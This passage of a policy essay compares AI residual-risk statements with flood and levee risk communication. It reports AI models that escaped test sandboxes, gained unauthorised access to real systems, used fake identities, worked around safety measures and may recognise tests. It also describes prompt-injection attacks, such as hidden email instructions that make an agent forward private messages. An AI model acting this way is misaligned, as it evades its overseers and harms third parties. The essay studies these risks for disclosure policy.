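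Withdrawal is even faster. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling the model. By contrast, people in Ouazad and Kahn's simulation stay on the floodplain for decades after the levee has gone. An AI developer can end access whether or not its customers are ready, so the comparison with levees is too pessimistic for models that a company runs on its own computers. But a developer cannot end access to a model that people have already downloaded.

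A developer may be able to withdraw a model but unwilling to do so. Anthropic objected to the order partly because so many people had access to Fable 5, and the objection would carry more weight after years of heavy use. Kydland and Prescott's settlers similarly relied on their numbers to secure flood protection. Customers who expect a developer to patch a popular model and keep it running have little reason to prepare for losing it.

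Some exposure also remains after a model is withdrawn. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, the code it had already written stayed in customers' systems. Any mistake in that code would remain, and the customers would have lost the tool they might have used to find it.

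## What a statement of AI residual risk would have to say

An AI developer can cut its failure rate and still end up with more failures, because use may grow faster than the rate falls. The expected number is

failures per day = uses per day × share of uses in which a failure gets past the safeguard.

Suppose people use a system 1 million times a day and a harmful failure gets through in 1% of uses, or 10,000 times a day. The developer improves the safeguard until a failure gets through in only 0.1% of uses, then opens the system to the public, and daily use reaches 20 million. Now 20,000 failures get through each day. The developer could truthfully announce that the failure rate had fallen by 90%, even though the number of failures had doubled.

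A levee increases expected flood losses under the same condition, when the loss per flood grows by a larger factor than the chance of a flood falls. Access to an AI model can grow tenfold overnight, as it did when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, while towns behind levees rarely grow that much.

The release may still have been right despite the extra failures, because each use is ten times safer and the 19 million new uses presumably benefit someone. If use would have reached 20 million a day even without the safeguard, the safeguard prevents 180,000 failures a day. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know the failure rate of 0.1%, while a government deciding whether to regulate it, or a hospital that treats the people it harms, needs to know the total of 20,000 failures a day.

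### Harm that strikes many users at once

The average also doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or all together. Suppose another system with 20 million daily users, each using it once, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of failing for everyone and otherwise works perfectly. It also averages 20,000 failures a day, but it has about a 31% chance each year of at least one day with 20 million failures.

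*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) explains that safety engineers call these two kinds of risk individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the measure behind the Dutch limit for dikes, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people. An AI developer could similarly publish the failure rate per use and the number of users that a single flaw could reach, with an estimate of how likely a flaw is to reach that many users in a year.

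The second figure matters most for AI agents that read messages from other people. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, for example telling the agent to forward its owner's private messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instructions while summarising its inbox. A success rate of 0.1% could mean either that every attack has a small chance of working or that one attack in a thousand works on almost every agent.

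### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gives the same share for signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

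These percentages measure how many people may need help, but not how often the replies fail them. This is like counting the houses on low ground without recording how often the levee breaks. OpenAI reports that a model update cut the share of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but it doesn't give the remaining share. If the number of such conversations grew by a factor of 2.9, the number of unsatisfactory replies would return to its earlier level.

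OpenAI also reports that the updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, a real failure rate of 1% would mean 12,000 failures a week, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200. The published figures are not enough to tell which is closer.

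It is easy to lose track of what a percentage is a share of. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, and OpenAI separately reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The heise online article *ChatGPT* reported both as shares of conversations and arrived at 1.2 million conversations a week. One person can have many conversations, so the number of conversations could be considerably higher.

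It is also hard to estimate a yearly share from a weekly one. In a fixed group of users, the share in crisis at some point during the year would be 0.15% if the same people were in crisis every week, and 7.5% if each week's cases were a fresh random draw. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection method adds further uncertainty. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%.

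The definition of a failure is uncertain. OpenAI measured replies against its own guidelines, and the clinicians who rated them agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A rate per reply may also miss harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI later described recognising risk that "only becomes clear over time" as a difficult, long-term challenge. The most important missing fact is what happened to people after a poor reply, which is also the hardest for a company to find out.

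### Attacks on browsing agents

Anthropic publishes much more detail about prompt injection. Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it tested the model as a browsing agent in 110 simulated environments, each containing an attack the agent was certain to encounter. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment. With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 10 of the environments (9%). With "auto mode" on, none succeeded. Auto mode combines probes, which look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

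If the 110 environments were a random sample of those in which an agent might be attacked, zero successes would still be compatible with up to 2.7% of such environments being vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

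A test on programming tasks shows how much the attacker matters. The security firm Gray Swan built an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks. The firm then trained a stronger attacker and repeated the test on the same model.

| Attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Without probes, share of attempts | 9.26% | 56.87% |
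| With probes, share of attempts | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| With probes, tasks with at least one success | 18 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The rate rose about sixfold although the model had not changed. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker an unrealistically hard test, because it trains on the same tasks it later attacks and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts unnoticed. That is fair, but readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing which attacker it was measured against.

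One safeguard can also weaken another. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 hands suspicious requests to an older model. In the browsing test without auto mode, this happened in about 16% of attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of those attempts, compared with just under 1% of the attempts where Fable 5.1 answered. Tasks that trigger a switch may be riskier anyway, but in the tougher programming test, every successful attack came through the older model. A developer that tested each safeguard separately could miss this effect.

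The denominator in all these tests is attempted attacks. To estimate how many customers are harmed, one also needs to know how often agents meet an attack:

hijacked sessions = sessions × share that meet an attack × share of attacks that succeed.

If there were 10 million sessions a day, one in 10,000 contained an attack, and 0.27% of attacks succeeded, there would be about three hijackings a day. The browsing results give only the success rate. The share of sessions containing an attack will probably rise as agents become popular, since attackers will have more reason to plant hidden instructions.

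The browsing results also leave out customers who use Anthropic's Claude Cowork with auto mode off. Cowork always runs the probes, so these customers keep some protection, but the table covers only the model with no safeguards and the model with auto mode. The results also don't cover every route an attack can take. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports prompt injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5, but it also reports that the new model is in one respect more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves.

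Such figures go out of date quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. By then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results had begun to include switches to older models. By 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced the release of Fable 5.2, so the Fable 5.1 figures described the current version for only ten weeks.

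### Waymo's miles and its freeway pauses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the clearest denominator of the three companies. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). At that rate, total injury crashes would rise only if Waymo added more than 4.5 extra miles of driverless travel for each human-driven mile it replaced.

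The distance is long enough to compare injuries but too short to compare deaths. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. One or two more or fewer fatal crashes would greatly change the comparison.

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so the episode would not add to a count of injury crashes. But several cars made the same mistake, which suggests a flaw that the whole fleet might share.

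This is consistent with the 82%, because an average over all roads can look excellent while one kind of road remains dangerous. Passengers therefore need a separate figure for freeways. The public also needs an account of near misses and of faults that could affect every car on the same day.

### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the "residual risk" from each hazard, and from the system overall, to a level they judge acceptable. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and describe foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people. These instructions go to the organisations that deploy the system, not to everyone it affects. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to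 delay them.

General-purpose models fall under different rules. The EU's code of practice for them, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a report on each one. The report must justify accepting the remaining risks and list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification, which work much like an expiry date. They publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

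California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more to be public. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove details to protect security or trade secrets but must say what kind of information they removed and why. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This definition covers the harm that an average hides but would exclude 20,000 small failures a day.

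None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public how much use its conclusions allow for. Developers also tend to publish their main conclusion in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend) into numbered claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from such models as "low". The rating was previously "very low", according to the Fable 5.1 card.

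Anthropic raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company deserves credit for changing the rating, but readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold, just as "low" in the Stockton flood survey could mean almost anything.

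Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". For biological weapons, he asks Anthropic to make clear what test result would have led to a higher rating. A developer could state in advance which result would raise its rating, even if it could not estimate a probability.

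Where the Fable 5.1 card's summary does give a rate for misbehaviour, the rate has the problem described at the start of this section. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that the model worked around safety measures in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. The summary does not give the number of completions, so this could mean up to 100 cases if there were a million completions, or up to 100,000 if there were a billion.

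### Whether disclaimers change how people use AI

Most people who use AI will never open a system card. The warning they are most likely to see is a line under the chat box or a sentence in the answer, and experiments suggest its wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect.

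Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), tested three measures, including a disclaimer, on 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. The measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

A warning is more useful when it shows which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 10 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong. If a disclaimer on every answer leads the user to check 30 at random, they will find about 3 of the mistakes. If the AI instead flags 20 answers, 8 of them wrong, a user who checks only those 20 will find 8. Redfin's flood scores likewise had an effect where they varied from house to house, but not where they were nearly uniform.

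*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 but in 0.97% in 2025. The models also became much more accurate in those years, so fewer warnings may have been reasonable, and a routine "I am not a doctor" probably helped few people. But patients cannot tell from a missing warning how often the answers are still wrong. Similarly, when the levee at Spanos Park West took the subdivision off the flood map, residents could not tell from that change how deep the water could get.

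### Seven entries for an honest statement

The entries below are a proposal. No law requires this set, and nobody has tested whether publishing them would change what people do. The flood findings show how leaving out any one of them can mislead people.

| Entry | Flood finding behind it |
|---|---|
| What the developer tested the safeguard against | USACE kept rating New Orleans's walls by an outdated storm, and some broke before the water reached the top |
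| The failure rate and its denominator | People bought more insurance when they saw 26% over 30 years instead of 1% a year, though the risk was the same |
| The amount of use for which the statement holds | Enough new building can cancel the benefit of a higher levee |
| What a failure would look like | Almost half of the Stockton respondents underestimated the depth of a flood after a breach or did not know it |
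| Who bears the harm | Levees on Sny Island raise floods in Hannibal, outside the district they protect |
| What the reader should do | In Sacramento, 70% of owners kept flood insurance after a campaign that offered a cheaper policy |
| When the statement expires | Eleven months after finishing New Orleans's new system, USACE warned that it might soon be inadequate |

The evidence for including advice to readers is the weakest. Redfin's scores changed people's choices without any advice, and Sacramento's owners might have kept their insurance anyway. Advice seems worth including mainly because it takes only one sentence.

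For an invented email agent with 200,000 customers, the whole statement could be this short:

> The company tested the agent with 2,000 emails containing hidden instructions, written by people who could study its replies. Four emails (0.2%) succeeded. Customers receive 50 million emails a day, and about 1 in 10,000 contains such an attack, so about 10 attacks succeed each day. An attack that worked on every customer could reach all 200,000 within a day. A successful attack would most likely make the agent forward private messages, which would harm customers and the people who write to them. Customers should require approval before the agent sends anything outside their organisation. This statement expires on 31 March, or earlier if the company changes the model or customers receive more than 100 million emails a day.

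The limit of 100 million emails matters as much as the date. If use doubled and nothing else changed, there would be 20 successful attacks a day, and the company would have to decide again whether that was acceptable. The Dutch review their dike standards every twelve years for a similar reason.

### Too uncertain, too useful to attackers, or unread

Researchers do not agree on how to measure many AI risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" to the speed of technological change. Flood estimates are also deeply uncertain, and *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (Cooper, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that ignoring the uncertainty can make the risk look smaller than it is.

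Where there is data, the statement should give a range. Four successes in 2,000 attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.5%, so the email company should report between 3 and 26 successful attacks a day. This range accounts only for chance variation in the test, and a better attacker could push the number above it. Even so, a customer who could not tolerate three successful attacks a day would know enough to decline.

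Developers sometimes have no basis for estimating a probability, such as that of a future universal jailbreak. But a developer knows how many customers depend on the same classifier and can publish that number without guessing when the classifier will fail. Inventing a probability would be worse than omitting it, because readers tend to trust precise figures. For example, The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" an entire class of attack rested largely on zero successes in 129 test scenarios.

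A success rate alone gives attackers little help, and Anthropic published the 56.87% figure without publishing the attacks. More specific facts are riskier to publish, because telling customers that one part of a system is weaker than the rest also tells attackers where to aim. A developer could reasonably publish the overall rate at once and explain the weakness after repairing it, as software companies often do with security flaws. It should say that it has withheld something, which is roughly what SB 53 requires. Saying nothing would protect customers only if attackers could not find the weakness themselves, and anyone with an account can look for it.

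The objection that few people would read the statement is harder to answer. Cooper and colleagues warn that technical detail can confuse people or make them trust the information less. They also report that flood experts expected the public to respond better to phrases such as "high risk" than to return periods. But people can take such a phrase to mean any number, so a short statement should give both the phrase and the number.

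The full version doesn't need many readers. An insurer, a journalist or a large company's security team can read it and pass on what matters, as Redfin passed on First Street's flood estimates to house buyers who never saw the underlying model. Everyone else needs one or two lines when they decide. The email agent could show this when a customer first gives it access to an inbox: "About 10 attacks a day succeed across all customers. Require approval for outgoing mail?"

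A developer could test those lines more easily than California could test its letter, by showing them to a random half of new customers and comparing how many in each half turn on approval. If the lines make no difference, the developer could turn approval on by default for everyone. Anthropic has already made auto mode the default in its programming tool, which protects customers who have read nothing about prompt injection.

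## Who should state residual risk, the builder or an outsider

Most entries in an honest statement need facts that only the developer has. In the last example, only the email company can count the emails its customers receive or the accounts that share one filter. But the company also sells the agent, so readers may wonder how hard it tried to break its own product.

An outsider, such as a government institute or a university team, loses no sales by reporting bad news, but it often sees only what the builder chooses to show. Outsiders also have their own interests. A consultant wants the next contract, and a campaigning group may raise more money after an alarming finding. US levee accreditation relies more on the builder's side, since the levee's owner or the local government applies with evidence that an engineer has certified.

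### Three inquiries into the same broken walls

After Hurricane Katrina, several teams investigated the failure of the New Orleans levees and floodwalls. USACE, which had designed most of the system, set up a task force of about 150 experts from government, universities and industry. The University of California, Berkeley, led a second inquiry, funded by the National Science Foundation. Louisiana's transport department commissioned a third from a team led by researchers at Louisiana State University.

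All three concluded that some of the canal walls had broken before water reached the top. They also agreed on much of the mechanism. High water bent the walls and opened a gap between the steel and the soil on the canal side, so the water pushed on the wall at a greater depth. USACE officials had at first said the storm had overwhelmed the walls, and the university researchers had publicly disputed this within weeks. The task force therefore contradicted its sponsor's first explanation. When its draft report came out in June 2006, the head of USACE publicly accepted that the agency's design had failed.

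The inquiries differed over how foreseeable the failures were. The task force treated the gap as something the designers had not anticipated. The Berkeley team replied that a gap had opened in USACE's own 1985 load test, which USACE had used to justify shallower steel. They also disagreed about the larger of the two breaches that flooded the Lower Ninth Ward. The task force blamed water that spilled over the wall and dug away the soil behind it, while the Berkeley team thought seepage under the wall was the more likely cause. If seepage was the cause, more of the blame falls on the design and less on the storm.

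The task force had USACE's design files, laboratories and staff. The outside teams took their own soil samples but depended on USACE for records and for entry to the sites it was repairing, and their members complained of delays. The outside teams were freer to choose their questions. USACE had told its task force to explain how the system performed, not who had made which decision, while the outside teams examined both. USACE later commissioned Woolley and Shabman's unflattering history of those decisions. A builder can therefore commission frank work, but it also decides which questions to study first.

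The American Society of Civil Engineers reviewed the task force's work, and USACE paid for the review. Raymond Seed, who led the Berkeley team, complained in 2007 that the two organisations were too close. A panel the society appointed to look into such complaints recommended funding large reviews from a separate source.

Outsiders could also make mistakes or be vulnerable to pressure. In 2015 Seed and another member of the Berkeley team said that their inquiry had blamed the local levee board too much. Louisiana State University did not renew the contract of Ivor van Heerden, who had led the Louisiana team. He sued, claiming retaliation for criticism of USACE, and the university settled. A university that receives federal research money is not fully independent of a federal agency.

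### Statements from whoever would pay

The state of California sends a yearly letter to people behind levees, though it is neither the builder nor a disinterested outsider. In 1986 a levee on the Yuba River broke at Linda and flooded thousands of people. Local builders had made it out of loose mining debris early in the twentieth century, and the state had later taken it into its flood-control system. In *Paterno v. State of California* (2003), an appeals court held the state liable as if it had planned and built the levee itself. The court found that the state had had ample opportunity to examine the levee and could have fixed it at a reasonable cost. California settled for more than $400 million, and in 2007 the legislature passed the flood laws that led to the letter.

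A state that may have to pay for the next breach has good reason to inspect its levees, to want property owners insured, and to warn them of the risk. But it may prefer a vague warning, because a letter admitting that one particular levee is weak could become evidence in a lawsuit, whereas saying that "levees reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk commits the state to nothing.

In the Netherlands, the regional water authority that manages a dike assesses it against the legal standard, and the national inspectorate reviews the assessments and reports on the whole country. The water authority pays only 10% of the cost of strengthening most primary dikes, so it has less reason to play down a weakness than a builder who must pay for the whole repair. But the inspectorate belongs to the ministry that pays half the cost, and the ministry might prefer to hear that dikes are sound.

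Organisations with opposite incentives are a better safeguard than a single honest one, and unfavourable results are disclosed under this system, including the finding that 62% of segments are below standard. But the ministry prescribes the assessment methods that the water authorities use, so if a method is too cautious or too generous, the assessor and the inspector may both make the same mistake.

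### Two accounts of the July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could hack a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 left the simulation and attacked a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm but calls it a serious incident. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour.

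AISI was an outsider to the model but had built the test, so both AISI and Anthropic had something to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out early on that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off. AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the model and leaves most of the discussion of the test's security to other AISI publications.

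Anthropic and AISI both acknowledged their own part. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI conceding in August that its design choices had partly "enabled the behaviour". AISI counted 10 runs out of 122 (8%) in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, though it added that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic gave a figure that looks worse for its model by reporting Mythos 5's runs separately, where the share was 9 out of 43 (21%).

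Accounts differ on why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible reasons are better training and a greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 carried an attack to its last stage in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests, though a developer could present the lower attack rates as evidence that the problem is fixed.

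More information about training might help settle this. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they lack this information, which limits what they can conclude about causes. Anthropic has it, but also has more reason to prefer the flattering explanation. If a residual-risk statement included "0%", readers would need AISI's caveat beside it.

AISI's experiments are also evidence against relying on a model's answers about itself. Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated situations where it answered, when researchers asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. A developer who only asked the questions would have judged the model much safer than its behavior in the task showed.

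The two accounts are less independent than the New Orleans inquiries were. A few researchers from each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and the groups discussed their findings as they worked. This arrangement gave AISI better access than the Berkeley team had, but it makes agreement between the two accounts weaker evidence. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a third review.

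### Checking the builder's own report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, usually after reading material the public can't see. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR agreed with the company that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the later model Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

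The next review was much less favourable. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, though the risk could still be very low. METR had sent comments on an earlier version. It published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can trace how its assessment changed (METR, 2026).

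Preparing for outside review can also improve the builder's own search. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find the three incidents of unauthorised access that it disclosed in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

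Under an agreement, Anthropic granted METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks to investigate the incidents, with an extension only if both sides agree. Such a review can also be optional. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

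An outsider can also write the whole report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot see the redacted material, but they know that METR has checked it. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers also worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the company's monitoring software. Few outsiders get that much access, and the arrangement again depended on the company's consent.

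### When builder and outsider agree

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the result supports the "Critical" rating OpenAI had already given the models for hacking ability. That is the highest rating on OpenAI's scale, so the company can't have been trying to reassure anyone on this point.

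However, they agree about the hazard, not the residual risk. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, which is like measuring the height of a river but not its levee, and it warns that the results do not describe models in public use.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside review depends on staff who can talk to the reviewers. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

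The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being fired, by OpenAI's account, over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes them as fearing that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

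OpenAI has not published what the three shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the firings were justified. A company needs rules about confidential material, and an evaluator who leaked it would soon lose access everywhere. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, whichever account is right. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect the company's secrets and the employees who answer questions.

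### Outside testing "where appropriate"

The Paris Call, a declaration of 9 November 2026, shows how much governments and developers have publicly committed to. In the text on Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence says this should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could therefore decline an evaluation it considers inappropriate without breaking that promise.

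Other parts of the declaration are firmer. The signatories commit to safety standards under national oversight, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a common format. Policy makers promise secure channels for whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

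### A builder's draft and a right to check it

It seems best for the builder to write the statement and for an outsider with guaranteed access to check it and publish the result. Suppose the builder overlooks 30 of every 100 serious flaws, and an outside reviewer also overlooks 30% of those it could find. If the reviewer can see everything, 9 flaws escape both. If half of the 30 are visible only in records the reviewer never receives, those 15 and 4 or 5 of the others escape both, for a total of about 20, roughly twice as many as with full access.

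The email company and the reviewer could divide the entries between them. The company should report the amount of use, because only it can count the emails, and the reviewer should be able to inspect the count. The reviewer should choose the attackers, because the success rate depends heavily on them. The reviewer should also list who bears the harm, because a developer may overlook people who never use its product.

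The right to check would have to come from a law or from a contract that the developer cannot cancel after bad news. It should include the right to publish a disagreement, from which the developer could remove secrets but not conclusions. The money should come from a separate source, as the engineering society's panel recommended, perhaps a fund that all large developers pay into. Even then, the few people who can do this work may hope for a job at the companies they review.

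Speed is a harder problem, because an eight-week review would have used up most of the ten weeks for which Fable 5.1 was the current version. Developers could publish their own statement on the day of release, mark it as unchecked, and add the reviewer's findings later. For the most dangerous models, a government might reasonably require the review before release and accept the delay.

An outside check can also create false security. Customers could read "independently reviewed" as a promise of safety, as some Stockton residents read "Zone X". The reviewer should therefore list what it did not examine. For the email agent, one more sentence would be enough: "An outside reviewer repeated the test with its own attacks but did not check our estimate of how many attacks customers receive."
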